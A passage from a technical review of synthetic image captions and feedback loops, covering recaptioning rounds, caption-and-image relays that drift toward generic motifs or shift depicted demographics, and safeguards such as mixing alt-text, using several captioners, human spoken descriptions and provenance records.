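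Eleven people also compared captions of 200 images and chose the one with fewer hallucinations. They preferred captions from later rounds to the original text 71.6 per cent of the time. Against captions from rounds 1, 2 and 3, the figures were 54.6, 55.6 and 48.3 per cent, all close to an even split. The large preference over the original text suggests that the judges rewarded detail, because a web caption of about 12 words has little room for hallucination.

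Fang and colleagues attribute the gains to knowledge passing from the instruction data into the much larger set of captions. They suspect that the gains stopped because every round used the same task, general description, which relies heavily on the language model's priors. They then tuned a copy of the model on a million conversations about the positions of objects in 3D scenes and had it write captions too, which raised the average to 64.0. Min and colleagues' finding that models learn well from captions within their own abilities may also help explain the early gains.

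Besides the real images and the reset weights, four kinds of training data anchored the loop in every round: each image's original text, web pages that the team did not recaption, GPT-4V captions from the ShareGPT4V collection, and the instruction data. The paper tested removing only one of these anchors, the original text, and only for a single round. Without it, the average score was 62.1 instead of 63.1, and accuracy on questions about which objects are present fell from 84.2 per cent before recaptioning to 81.0 per cent. Nobody has run the loop for four rounds without the original text, so it is unclear whether its results would have declined.

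Test scores are also a poor measure of style, names or variety. The paper follows one photograph through the rounds, with the original caption "Boris Johnson riding on the street". Every later caption calls the former British prime minister just "a man". His jacket is blue in the first round, gray in the second and black in the third. The first-round caption includes a bicycle basket that isn't there, and the second-round caption misreads a sign as "Bacardi". Fang and colleagues say that later rounds keep only what the model can identify with confidence, and the third-round caption does drop both errors. It also describes the man as conveying "a sense of joy and freedom".

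Embellishment thus persisted through three rounds of an otherwise successful loop, at least for this picture. The prompts may be partly responsible, since one asked for the image's "narrative elements", although another told the model to minimise aesthetic description. The GPT-4V captions in the training data are another possible source. One photograph can't show whether embellishment became more or less common, and an average over questions with factual answers would not reveal such a change.

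Early gains also level off in *Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel* (2025), which retrains several vision-language models over multiple rounds using one another's feedback. Their average score over 15 tests stops rising after the third round. This pattern may not require retraining. *RICO* (2025) uses fixed models to correct a caption repeatedly, and most of its gains come in the first two steps.

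Further improvement seems to need information from outside the model. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had one model write chart-drawing programs, generate chart images and answer questions about charts. Running a program shows exactly what its chart contains, so the model could train on pictures with known contents. Three rounds raised its accuracy on chart questions from 26.6 to 31.7 per cent, while ordinary continued training of the same model reached only 27.3. Most of the gain came from the checked examples, and choosing examples that targeted the model's weaknesses added little. Photographs have no such program behind them, so a captioner has no equally reliable check.

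Developers can also design the training procedure to limit drift. In every round, *Towards Self-Refinement of Vision-Language Models with Triangular Consistency* (2025) uses new real images and adds the original training examples to the synthetic ones. In *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (2026), which trains a model to ask questions about images, each new version proposes questions, but the original model rewrites and filters them. This limits how far the training text can drift, but it also ties every later version to the original model's standards for selecting and wording questions.

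### Distance from practice

The BLIP-2 loop is the least like ordinary recaptioning. Developers train on millions of images and usually use each one a few times, whereas BLIP-2 was trained on the same 1,000 photographs hundreds of times. Its broken grammar is therefore a poor guide to how large models will behave. The early rise in CLIP score is more relevant, because real caption chains have only two or three rounds and developers often use such scores to choose captions.

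He and colleagues' loop is closer in one respect, since a fresh model trains on each set of reports, but it covers a much narrower subject than a web collection. It also excluded all human text and review. Radiologists normally correct draft reports, which would restore some missed findings. He and colleagues acknowledge that contamination in real hospitals may be more gradual, but the safety score in their experiment fell below their threshold for clinical use after a single round. Even a short chain may therefore not be safe where the text is formulaic and the important cases are rare.

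Fang and colleagues' loop most resembles what developers do, because it used web images at a fairly large scale, mixed old and new text, and trained each model from scratch. But the same approach may not succeed on datasets where synthetic captions entirely replace the original text, such as GPIC.

In all three main experiments, the model also learns from the output of its own earlier version. In documented chains, captions often pass between different companies' models, which may correct some of one another's errors or spread them. Vu and colleagues studied such exchanges between language models, but there seems to be no comparable experiment with captioners.

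The most informative experiment not yet run would replace all the text accompanying a varied set of web images in every round and train a new captioner each time. A second chain would keep the original text. To detect the changes described in earlier sections, the researchers would need to count correct names, omissions and embellishments as well as hallucinations. They would also need to repeat each chain several times, because an apparent trend in a single run could be due to chance. Fang and colleagues estimate that recaptioning costs about 12 US cents per 1,000 images, so captioning a million images for five rounds would cost about 600 dollars, far less than training the models.

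## Image and caption relays without retraining

In an image and caption relay, a captioner describes an image, a text-to-image model draws a new image from the description, the captioner describes that image, and so on. Both models' weights stay fixed. Conde, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence*, started one relay with a photograph of a child playing with a frisbee on a beach. By the fifth step, the child had disappeared. By the tenth, the beach was gone too, and the image showed people in long cloaks standing in groups. By the nineteenth, it showed robed figures gathering beneath a glowing mandala among planets and galaxies.

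This looks a lot like model collapse, and people often cite relays as evidence about training. No model was trained in the relay study that Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes, for example, but the article presents the study as a partial answer to what happens once AI starts training on its own output.

A relay differs from a caption loop in two ways. The captioning model stays the same throughout, so any change in its captions comes from the pictures it receives. Each new picture is also generated from the previous caption, so if that caption leaves out a child in the picture, the generator has no information that there was one. A caption loop with fixed images would return to the original photograph.

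### One rule, applied repeatedly

In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) analyse the same kind of process for text. A language model rephrases a sentence, then rephrases the result, and so on. The model has no memory of earlier versions, so each new sentence depends only on the current one, which makes the process a Markov chain. The probability P(s′|s) that sentence s becomes sentence s′ stays the same as long as the model, prompt and decoding settings do.

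They also treat translation into another language and back as a single step made of two rules. A relay has the same form, with an image in the middle:

P(s′|s) = Σ_x C(s′|x) G(x|s)

G(x|s) is the probability that the generator draws image x from caption s, and C(s′|x) is the probability that the captioner describes x as s′. If v lists the probabilities of the starting captions and P is the table of probabilities of going from each caption to each possible next one, then v Pⁿ gives the caption probabilities after n rounds of drawing and captioning. Retraining would change P after every round. Iterated learning also leads to a Markov chain, but each step includes a new learner.

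With greedy decoding, the text chains usually fell into a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With sampling, GPT-4o-mini wrote an average of 104 to 163 different sentences in 500 steps, depending on the source of the first sentence, and it was still producing new ones in the last 50 steps in at least 66 per cent of chains. Yet when Geng and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities, about ten sentences per chain accounted for 62 to 74 per cent of the expected long-run time.

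The long-run mix of pictures in a relay can likewise be stable even if the relay never settles on one picture. Suppose a relay only ever shows a lighthouse or a library. A lighthouse leads to another lighthouse 98 per cent of the time, and a library to another library 94 per cent of the time. In the long run, lighthouses take up 75 per cent of the steps, whatever the first picture was. But the relay never stops switching, and an average run of lighthouses lasts 50 steps. Someone who started watching at a lighthouse and stopped after 20 steps would see no change two times out of three.

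### Seven hundred relays and twelve motifs

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, ran 700 relays of 100 steps each between Stable Diffusion XL and the captioner LLaVA, with 100 relays at each of seven captioner temperatures from 0.1 to 1.3. They used a language model to write 100 starting prompts and repeatedly replaced the least distinctive ones to make the set more varied.

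One relay began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. The captions changed most at the start. The average distance in meaning between consecutive captions (0 means no difference) levelled off after about 20 steps, at about 0.13 for low temperatures and 0.22 for high ones. The final captions were 0.85 to 0.87 away from the starting prompts.

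The team then sorted the 700 final captions into groups with k-means, a method that divides data into a chosen number of clusters. They chose 12 clusters because adding more brought little improvement. The groups included stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city scenes at night. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music".

The count of 12 groups is less reliable than it seems. When the team analysed each temperature separately, they found between 14 and 20 groups, and the whole collection can't contain fewer kinds of picture than one of its parts. They interpret the lower total as a sign that different temperatures lead to the same motifs, but it also shows how much the count depends on the sample. Some groups are very broad, such as the one for domestic scenes and food. A count for the 100 starting prompts would be a useful baseline. The repetition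 of specific details is more convincing than the count. At a temperature of 0.9, relays with different starting prompts repeatedly ended with a lonely tree or a room with three tall windows.

The instructions may have contributed to the drama. The team told LLaVA to describe each image in "vivid, artistic terms", which invites embellishment, and to use no more than 50 words, which forces it to leave things out. They acknowledge that the word limit may strengthen convergence. They tried longer descriptions, but found that their distance measure wasn't comparable between short and long texts.

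They also tested every combination of four image generators and four captioners, with 40 relays for each. The relays again ended in clusters of similar images, which varied slightly between combinations. The choice of captioner explained 13.6 per cent of the variation in how far the captions moved, and the choice of generator only 0.2 per cent. Most of the rest was variation between relays with the same pair of models. These figures measure only how far the captions moved, so they don't show that the captioner determines which motifs appear. Several of the models are closely related, including two versions of Stable Diffusion.

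The team extended some relays to 1,000 steps. The image from step 100 often seemed to keep coming back, but relays occasionally jumped between motifs. We would expect this pattern if each motif had a high chance of leading to itself, as in the lighthouse example. The team looked at these long runs only informally, so it did not estimate how often jumps happen.

### A study that found no convergence

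Conde and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with OpenAI's GPT-4o as captioner and DALL-E 3 as generator.

| | Hintze and colleagues | Conde and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 100 written prompts | 60 photographs from MS-COCO |
| Caption length | Up to 50 words | Up to 1,000 tokens |
| Steps | 100 | 39 |
| Main comparison | Groups of captions with similar meanings | Average similarity of images and of wording |
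| Conclusion | Relays converge on 12 motifs | Relays diverge from the original without converging |

The photographs showed people, elephants, toilets, trains, apples or fire hydrants, with ten photographs of each subject. The original subject still appeared in 68 per cent of the images after ten steps and in 40 per cent after 39. Fire hydrants were the most likely to disappear. Toilets often disappeared while the bathroom remained, so the images stayed similar overall despite losing their subject.

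The two studies found much the same pattern within a single relay, with the content moving quickly away from the starting point and then changing at a fairly steady rate. Conde and colleagues ruled out convergence because successive images didn't keep getting more similar. Hintze and colleagues saw the same levelling off in the rate of change as a sign that the relay had reached an equilibrium.

The studies seem to disagree about whether different relays end up in the same places. Conde and colleagues found that the average similarity between relays stayed constant from the first step to the last. But that average could stay flat, or even fall, while every relay moved to one of 12 shared motifs. At the start, each photograph shares its subject with nine of the other 59, or 15 per cent. If 60 relays ended up spread evenly over 12 motifs, each would share its motif with four of the other 59,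 or about 7 per cent.

The image measure is also strict. It gave pictures of two nearly identical bathrooms a similarity of only 0.51 and two unrelated pictures 0.20, so pictures of two different lighthouses might score as barely similar.

Conde's team also looked for temporary stability, defined as at least four consecutive comparisons with above-median similarity. They found such a stretch in 95 per cent of relays, with an average length of 6.2 comparisons. If each comparison were a coin toss, about 74 per cent of relays would have one, and the average length would be about five, so chance explains a good part of the result. One relay is still a clear example. It produced churches from step 18 to step 31, then a futuristic scene, then churches again until step 37, much like the jumps in the longer relays.

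The models and caption lengths differ too, so GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 may really have more varied end points. Both teams published their captions, and grouping both sets by meaning with the same method would make the comparison fairer.

The starting point could also matter. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) describes a relay that began with the words "a happy day". The generator had to invent a scene, the captioner included the invented details in the next prompt, and the generator added more. Relays that began with an image stayed much closer to it, although the frisbee relay shows that starting with a photograph doesn't guarantee stability.

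### Age, gender and ethnicity

Relays can also change who appears in the pictures. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) started with images from two datasets, RAF-DB, which contains faces labelled by emotion, and PHASE, which contains everyday scenes labelled by activity and emotion. LLaVA-NeXT described each image, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated a new one from the description.

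| Starting images | Group | Original images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy faces (RAF-DB) | Women and girls | 59.1% | 92.0% |
| Happy faces (RAF-DB) | People aged 40 or over | 25.0% | 7.9% |
| Happy faces (RAF-DB) | Asian people | 16.4% | 0.7% |
| Happy faces (RAF-DB) | Black people | 8.2% | 19.7% |
| Dance and music (PHASE) | Women and girls | 22.8% | 66.2% |
| Dance and music (PHASE) | Younger people | 33.1% | 85.8% |

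These categories describe how people look in the images, not how they identify. The changes don't always follow stereotypes. The share of women and girls rose from about 9 to 20 per cent in images of sport, which people often associate with men, and from about 34 to 84 per cent among angry faces in RAF-DB.

The captioner had instructions to focus on the person's emotion or activity and ignore other aspects, and it mostly wrote "person" or "they". The generator then had to supply an age, a gender and an ethnicity. This suggests that the results largely show whom Stable Diffusion draws when a caption describes a happy person and little else.

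The main experiment doesn't show that the bias grows with repetition, because each image went through only one description and one redrawing. Dogan and colleagues chose a single round because consecutive outputs in small trials soon became similar. One such trial, which ran five steps from a written prompt for each of seven emotions, also produced mostly young, light-skinned women, but it was too small for statistical conclusions. Some of the change between the original and generated images could also come from the labelling, because the original images had labels from the datasets, whereas a LLaVA model labelled the generated ones.

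### Shared defaults and their effect on successors

In *Saying the Unsaid*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) used relays to find out what models tend to assume. They gave 400 pairs of things to draw, such as a cow and a cola can, to systems from OpenAI, StepFun and Qwen. Each system ran a five-round relay three times per pair. A pair's score was the share of rounds in which the description still mentioned both things.

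In OpenAI's system, 246 of the pairs lost at least one item during the relays. Scores from any two systems correlated at about 0.5, so the systems tended to preserve and lose the same pairs. Similarity in meaning or appearance couldn't explain which pairs survived; the cow and the cola can, for instance, stayed together. With only three relays per pair, the scores are noisy, and the true agreement between systems may be higher.

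Relays need no access to a model's weights or training data, and they make a slight preference visible by applying it repeatedly. But they can't show where the preference came from. Hintze and colleagues suspect that stock photography and tourist pictures are too common in the training data, and compare the relays to chains of people who retell a story. Safir, Blackwell and Debnath (2026), in *Resisting epistemic loss in AI image generation*, object to the comparison because the data heavily favour Western and English-language material. In their own work, DALL-E 3 misrepresented Bangladeshi clothing such as the lungi, even when given detailed prompts.

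The two positions are closer than they seem, because a prior in iterated learning also reflects earlier data. A chain of people would likewise reproduce any unevenness in what they had been taught. Neither team varied the training data, which would directly test its influence.

Predicting a successor's behavior from a relay is harder still. A generator's tendency to draw lighthouses has no effect on a captioner that describes real photographs of kitchens. The captioner's omissions do matter, but differently than in a relay. If it describes a photograph of an old man as "a happy person", the training set still contains the photograph of the old man. A text-to-image model trained on that pair may learn less about the words "old man", but the pair doesn't train it to draw young women instead. The risk of such substitutions is greater when developers add generated images to the training set,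 as they did for i1.

Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) compared fixed and retrained image generators directly, though without captions, in *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*. They describe both processes as Markov chains, but with retraining, each state is the distribution of a whole dataset rather than a single image. In one experiment, a fixed generator repeatedly drew new images from numerical summaries of its previous ones. In another, they trained a new generator from scratch each round on the previous generator's images.

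On a small set of ImageNet photographs, the fixed generator's pictures turned into tangled objects that still loosely resembled their original category, and the pictures within each category became more varied. With retraining, most recognisable objects disappeared within five rounds, leaving textures and patches of colour, and the pictures within each category became less varied. The retrained generators worked from category labels instead of image summaries, so retraining may not account for the whole difference.

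## Human captions, mixed data and several captioners as safeguards

Developers can limit the harm from a caption feedback loop by keeping some of the original alt-text, using several captioners, or collecting new captions from people. None of these methods addresses every fault, so the choice depends on which fault a developer most wants to prevent.

| Safeguard | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
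|---|---|---|
| Alt-text mixed with synthetic captions | Lost names, narrow vocabulary, one dominant style | False or missing visual detail |
| Several captions from one captioner | Repetitive wording, rare terms lost by chance | The captioner's habits, mistakes and gaps in knowledge |
| Several captioners | One dominant style, mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes and gaps that the captioners share |
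| New human captions | Inherited style and inherited mistakes | Names the describer doesn't know, and the style of any model that edits the text |

### Mixing alt-text with synthetic captions

OpenAI and Stability AI both kept some original captions in their training data, but for different reasons. OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 on 95 per cent synthetic captions and kept 5 per cent original ones so that the generator wouldn't overfit to patterns in the synthetic captions and respond badly to ordinary prompts. It tested several synthetic shares between 65 and 95 per cent, and the highest produced images that best matched their prompts. In 2024, Stability AI used equal parts of original and synthetic captions for Stable Diffusion 3, because the generator might otherwise forget concepts that the captioner hadn't learned. The mix scored higher than original captions alone on the GenEval benchmark,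 but Stability AI published no comparison with other shares.

In *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models*, Lai, Saveris and colleagues (2024) compared data mixes at Apple for all three kinds of successor. Their captioner was a small version of MM1, Apple's vision-language model, tuned on human captions that a language model had reformatted. It wrote short captions of 10 to 15 tokens and longer ones of 40 to 60. The team trained CLIP models and a generator with Stable Diffusion 3's design on each kind of text.

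| Training text | CLIP: ImageNet accuracy | CLIP: finding an image's caption | Generator: GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-text | 65.7% | 54.2% | 62.3 |
| Short synthetic captions | 49.1% | 57.0% | 66.1 |
| Longer synthetic captions | 27.3% | 52.3% | 59.1 |
| Alt-text and short captions | 66.6% | 66.7% | 65.5 |
| Alt-text and longer captions | 66.2% | 65.8% | 67.4 |

CLIP did best with about 40 to 50 per cent alt-text. Without alt-text, ImageNet accuracy fell sharply, mostly because the models had not learned the names of the classes. In a linear probe, which doesn't require those names, the model trained on longer captions reached 75.7 per cent, close to the alt-text model's 78.3 per cent.

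The team also tuned its captioner to fuse the alt-text into its own captions. CLIP trained on these fused captions reached only 39.0 per cent on ImageNet, much worse than when the two texts were kept separate. The captioner had learned to leave out unnecessary details from the alt-text, and it may have dropped many names as well.

The generator seems to have used alt-text differently. Adding it to the short synthetic captions didn't improve the GenEval score, but adding it to the longer ones raised the score by 8.3 points. GenEval's prompts are short, so the alt-text may have helped mainly by getting the generator used to short text. That would match i1's results, where a generator trained only on long captions did badly on the same prompts. GenEval scores were highest when the share of longer captions was 50 per cent, but scores on DSG, a benchmark that checks pictures against questions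 about the prompt, improved as the share rose.

The evidence for mixing in MM1 is weak. A mix with two thirds synthetic captions gave the best scores before instruction tuning, though mostly by small margins. With synthetic captions alone, the score on tasks without worked examples fell from 37.0 to 15.5. But in another comparison in the paper, a model trained only on the longer synthetic captions scored 37.1, so the fall may be a fluke. After instruction tuning, very detailed synthetic captions alone gave the best average (58.7), compared with 58.2 for the best mixes and 57.6 for alt-text.

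### Why the best share differs

CLIP's training objective explains much of its need for alt-text. Suppose a training batch contains ten birds of different species, all captioned "a small bird on a branch". Because the captions are identical, CLIP can at best give the right one a probability of 1/10. Its loss on these images can't fall below ln 10, or about 2.3, and learning to distinguish the species doesn't reduce it. If the captions name the species, the loss can approach zero, but only if the model learns to link each name to the right bird.

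The same ten captions are true and usable for training an image generator. It learns to draw a variety of small birds, although it can't draw a western kingbird on request. Irrelevant web captions do more harm than missing names, and fuller captions give the generator more to learn from.

The tests may exaggerate the difference. ImageNet requires 1,000 category names, whereas GenEval tests common objects, colours and positions, which captioners describe well. A generator benchmark on rare species or local landmarks might favour more alt-text.

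By 2026, some developers had stopped using alt-text to train generators, as Zeng and colleagues did for i1. Their prompt rewriting can't restore a name missing from the training captions, and i1's benchmarks might not reveal the loss. One prompt names the fashion model Lindsey Wixson but also describes her straw hat, red sunglasses and fur-trimmed top. A generator could follow most of that prompt even if it couldn't reproduce her likeness.

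The share of human text matters more if the successor goes on to write captions. In the earlier illustration, each new model corrupts 10 per cent of the correct statements it learns from and repeats every inherited error. If a fraction s of the training text is synthetic and the human captions are all correct, a model with error rate e has a successor with error rate 0.1 + 0.9se. The rate eventually settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.9s).

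| Synthetic share | Error rate after five generations | Long-run error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 18% |
| 95% | 37% | 69% |
| 100% | 41% | 100% |

In this example, including 5 per cent human text makes little difference over the first five generations, although it prevents complete failure in the long run. DALL-E 3 writes no captions, so training it on 95 per cent synthetic captions carried no such risk, but the same share could be a poor choice for a captioner.

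Alt-text also can't preserve names that a filter has already removed. In *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Zou and colleagues at Amazon (2024) filtered a billion web images down to 250 million. The number of distinct nouns in the text fell from 3.9 million to 1.2 million, though some of the lost nouns were probably misspellings and product codes. Adding synthetic captions nearly doubled the nouns per image, from 7.0 to 12.8, but most were nouns the collection already contained, and the number of distinct nouns rose only to 1.3 million.

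### Several captions from one captioner

The Amazon team also tested whether a generator benefits from several captions per image. A captioner similar to BLIP-2 wrote five for each image and ranked them by its confidence. During training, the generator received a synthetic caption half the time and the alt-text otherwise. One version always used the top-ranked synthetic caption, and another picked one of the five at random.

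| Training text | Prompt-following (TIFA) | Predicted human preference | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-text only | 0.810 | 0.345 | 17.9 |
| Alt-text and top caption | 0.833 | 0.513 | 18.3 |
| Alt-text and random caption from five | 0.835 | 0.524 | 18.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from having any synthetic captions. The random choice added very little, and FID got slightly worse.

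Zeng and colleagues found similarly small effects with a much stronger captioner. They trained generators on ImageNet-22K, a collection of 13.7 million labelled photographs, using either one or five long captions per image written by the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. Five captions raised the score on PRISM, a benchmark of prompt-following and visual appeal, from 50.8 to 51.9. The score on DPG, which tests long prompts, fell from 83.72 to 83.56. The benefit was larger when they trained on fewer images. They trained the final model on eleven datasets, using five captions per image for eight of them, two captions for another and one caption for the remaining two.

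They also tested cropping, which can turn a true caption into a false one. The generator trains on square pictures, so if the captioner sees the full photograph, it may describe a dog that the crop removes. Captioning the cropped picture avoids this, but the effect on scores was small and mixed. DPG rose from 83.16 to 83.72, and PRISM fell from 51.3 to 50.8. The team kept captioning cropped pictures partly because it was faster.

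These scores don't measure the main potential benefit of several captions in a loop, which is to keep rare terms from disappearing by chance. In the earlier example of ten kingbird photographs, each with a 10 per cent chance of getting the bird's name, the name had a 35 per cent chance of never appearing. With five independently sampled captions per photograph instead of one, that chance falls to 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. Greedy decoding would remove this benefit. Extra captions also can't add a name the captioner can't produce or correct a bias it repeats in every caption.

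### Several captioners

*MONET* used four captioners because relying on one can bias the captions and make a generator worse at handling unfamiliar prompts. Florence-2-Large wrote short captions similar to users' prompts, and InternVL3-8B, ShareGPT4V-7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote long ones.

Using several captioners could reduce the effect of one captioner's mistakes. For a labelled diagram of a plant, ShareGPT4V-7B listed an "intermodal cell" among the labels, while Gemini correctly read "Internode". Training on both captions dilutes the mistake but doesn't remove it.

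To test the idea, the developers captioned ImageNet with four models, not all of them among the final four. They trained one generator on each model's captions and a fifth on a random mix. The mix gave the best agreement between prompts and pictures, measured by LongCLIP, but also the worst FID (8.0). The generator trained only on ShareGPT4V's captions had the best FID (5.2).

The test prompts favoured the mix because they came in equal parts from the same four captioners. The mixed generator had seen all four styles in training, while each of the others had seen only one. The result shows that a generator handles familiar styles better, but not that a mix of captioners prepares it for prompts written by people. A fairer test would use human prompts, or captions from a fifth model that none of the generators had trained on.

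The benefit of several captioners also depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose k captioners have errors of the same size on average, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Averaging over them then reduces error as much as averaging over k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent captioners would. If ρ is 0.5, four captioners are equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to fewer than two.

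Captioners may make the same mistake because they use the same image encoder or language model, or trained on the same captions. ShareGPT4V-7B learned from GPT-4V's captions, so pairing it with another model trained on them would be a weaker safeguard than using two independent captioners. Some images can also mislead several models, as when Gemini-3-Pro wrongly listed a Safari icon and most checkers missed the error.

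No one seems to have directly measured how much shared ancestry matters, but indirect evidence suggests that mixing captioners varies style more than it improves accuracy. Tao and colleagues' classifier could identify the captioner almost perfectly from its text, so styles do differ. But in Zhao and colleagues' image and caption relays, systems from three companies tended to lose the same pairs of objects, with a correlation of about 0.5. That figure also reflects the image generators, so it can't be used directly as ρ.

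A fairly cheap direct test would have two captioners describe the same pictures and people mark the errors. If each captioner got 20 per cent of the details wrong and the errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same detail 4 per cent of the time. A much higher rate would mean the second captioner was a poor safeguard. Comparing related and unrelated pairs of captioners on the same pictures would then separate the effect of shared ancestry from that of difficult images.

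### Asking people to describe images aloud

Using human captions is the most direct way to stop models from training on their predecessors' captions. In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) used them to build Molmo, a family of vision-language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington. They wanted to find out how to build a strong model without copying a proprietary one. They also argue that using one vision-language model to build another is circular, because the method always needs an earlier model of the same kind.

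The team asked people to describe pictures aloud because people who type tend to mention only a few prominent things, need time to write long paragraphs, and can paste in a model's caption. A recording is evidence that a person described the picture.

At first, three annotators described each image aloud for at least 60 seconds. Later, the team used one annotator per image, who spoke for at least 90 seconds. This was more efficient and gave equally good results. Seven questions guided the descriptions. They covered the first impression, objects and their number, text, positions, subtle details, background, and style and colour. Software transcribed the speech, and a language model without access to the image merged or tidied the transcripts. The resulting dataset, PixMo-Cap, has 712,000 images and 1.3 million transcripts. Its captions average 196 words, compared with 11 for MS-COCO.

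Deitke and colleagues also had GPT-4o caption the same images and trained another version of Molmo on those captions. The table compares versions with about 7 billion parameters. The caption score combines precision and recall, and the last column is the average over 11 tests, most of which involve answering questions about images.

| Detailed captions in training | Caption score | Average of 11 tests |
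|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.9 |
| ShareGPT4V and similar GPT-4o captions, 158,000 images | 36.3 | 74.9 |
| PixMo-Cap, 178,000 images | 51.6 | 76.3 |
| PixMo-Cap, all 712,000 images | 54.1 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o captions of the PixMo-Cap images | 52.9 | 77.5 |

Molmo was not clearly better when trained on human captions than when trained on GPT-4o's. The version trained on human captions had a slightly higher caption score, but that score compares a model's captions with spoken human descriptions and so favours models trained on such descriptions. The version trained on GPT-4o's captions did better on the 11 tests, and people preferred it in 55 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties. The large gap between the two GPT-based datasets suggests that the choice of images mattered a great deal, although Deitke and colleagues also attribute it partly to improvements in GPT-4o.

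The argument for human captions therefore depends more on their independence than on test scores. None of these measures counts inherited phrases, embellishments or lost names. The caption score also doesn't show any trade-off between precision and recall, which matters because Min and colleagues found that training on detailed human captions made two models less precise.

Language models still had some influence on the text. One PixMo-Cap caption of a boat sketch ends with the claim that the detail "highlights the craftsmanship and artistry involved in this sketch". The annotator may have said something similar, but captioners produce this kind of embellishment. Molmo also trained on the raw transcripts, which keep more of the speakers' own wording. Training on both gave a caption score of 54.1, compared with 53.0 for the edited captions alone and 45.2 for the transcripts alone.

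The team also limited how far the style of one dataset spread to Molmo's other answers. The training prompts specified whether to produce a caption or a transcript and usually gave a rough length. For older datasets with unusual answer formats, a short tag identified the format, so that Molmo would use that format only on request. A developer could tag synthetic captions in the same way, but the tag would not correct errors in the captions.

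Other parts of PixMo relied more heavily on models. In one dataset, a model trained on PixMo-Cap described each image, and a language model used the description to answer an annotator's question. The annotator then accepted the answer or asked for a revision. In another part, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code that drew images of charts and documents, and GPT-4o mini helped write the training questions and answers for them. Both are vision-language models, although they worked only from text here. Molmo's image captions did not come from another vision-language model, but its other training data included text written by such models.

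Ai2 made a narrower claim about Molmo2, released in December 2025. It said it had collected the new datasets without closed vision-language models. That claim would still allow captions from open models, including Molmo.

### Descriptions in more languages

PixMo's annotators could describe what they saw but would not always know its local name. *DenseAnnotate* (Lin, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by asking people to describe culturally distinctive images in their own languages. The full collection, which also covers computer-generated 3D scenes, spans 20 languages and involved more than 1,000 annotators. It includes 8,746 captions for 3,531 images.

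Annotators spoke for at least a minute about each image and marked at least five objects with names in their own language. They could correct the automatic transcript, and the platform kept both versions, so a large difference between them could reveal that someone had pasted in a model's caption. GPT-4o then combined several people's transcripts into one caption. Since GPT-4o is a captioner, the final text may carry some of its style even though people supplied the content.

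The first tests are encouraging but small. The team tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL on 600 images with Chinese descriptions and tested it on 31 others. Three native speakers generally preferred the tuned model's captions to the original model's for recognising, explaining and richly describing cultural elements. The team did not compare the tuned model with one tuned on synthetic Chinese captions of the same images, so the gain could come partly from practice in writing long Chinese descriptions.

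Lin and colleagues also suggest that native speakers include cultural information that other people would miss. They collected descriptions from both groups for some images but did not report a comparison. A simple check would be to count the correct local names in each group's transcripts before GPT-4o edits them.

### Costs and tests over several generations

Alt-text is by far the easiest safeguard to add because it already exists, whereas extra captioners need computing time. Building *MONET* took about 175,000 hours of processor time, and captioning took 79 per cent of that, or roughly 138,000 hours. For GPIC, one small model captioned a collection of similar size in about 1,500 hours. That is about a ninetyfold difference, though the comparison is rough because the hardware and captions differed.

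Human speech is harder to scale. At the minimum of 60 seconds each, PixMo's 1.3 million transcripts represent about 21,700 hours of talking. Describing each image in a collection of 100 million for 90 seconds would take 2.5 million hours, not counting any checking. Human captions therefore make most sense where a small number can influence many others, such as in training a captioner, which is how Lai and colleagues used them at Apple. The synthetic captions are then only one step removed from people, although the captioner still adds its own mistakes and tendencies.

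Few of these safeguards have been tested over several generations. Fang et al. kept the original web text through all four rounds of their loop, but tested the effect of removing it for only one round. The test by He et al. of mixing real and synthetic reports used no images, so it is only indirect evidence about captions.

Hu and colleagues ran the only comparable test of a second captioner, but they kept that captioner frozen. Their experiment therefore can't show what happens when all the captioners retrain on one another's text, as they might if several companies used the same public datasets. Preference training against hallucination has gone through only two rounds.

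The Apple, Amazon, Ai2, i1, MONET and DenseAnnotate studies each cover a single step of inheritance. Their scores are a reasonable guide to training the next model, but they can't show how much human text a loop needs. A useful next experiment would run the same caption loop with 0, 5, 25 and 50 per cent human text, using alt-text in one set of runs and spoken descriptions in another, because alt-text should preserve more names and spoken descriptions more visual detail.

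## Recording and detecting where captions came from

Most safeguards depend on knowing which captions people wrote. A developer can't keep 20 per cent human text in a dataset, or leave out captions that descend from three earlier captioners, if the files don't include each caption's origin. A provenance record stores who or what wrote a caption, from which inputs and with which settings. Without one, developers have to guess the origin from the caption's wording.

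### What a record should hold

The first thing to record is the original text, because a recaptioning run that overwrites it can permanently lose names. A link to the web page is a poor substitute, since links can stop working. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* reports that about 76 per cent of the 372 million DataComp image addresses tried by April 2026 still returned a file. The original text can also expose mistakes in synthetic captions. One picture in *MONET* came with the text "A baby nurses while dad and brother look on", but none of its four synthetic captions mentions nursing, and they disagree about who is holding the baby.

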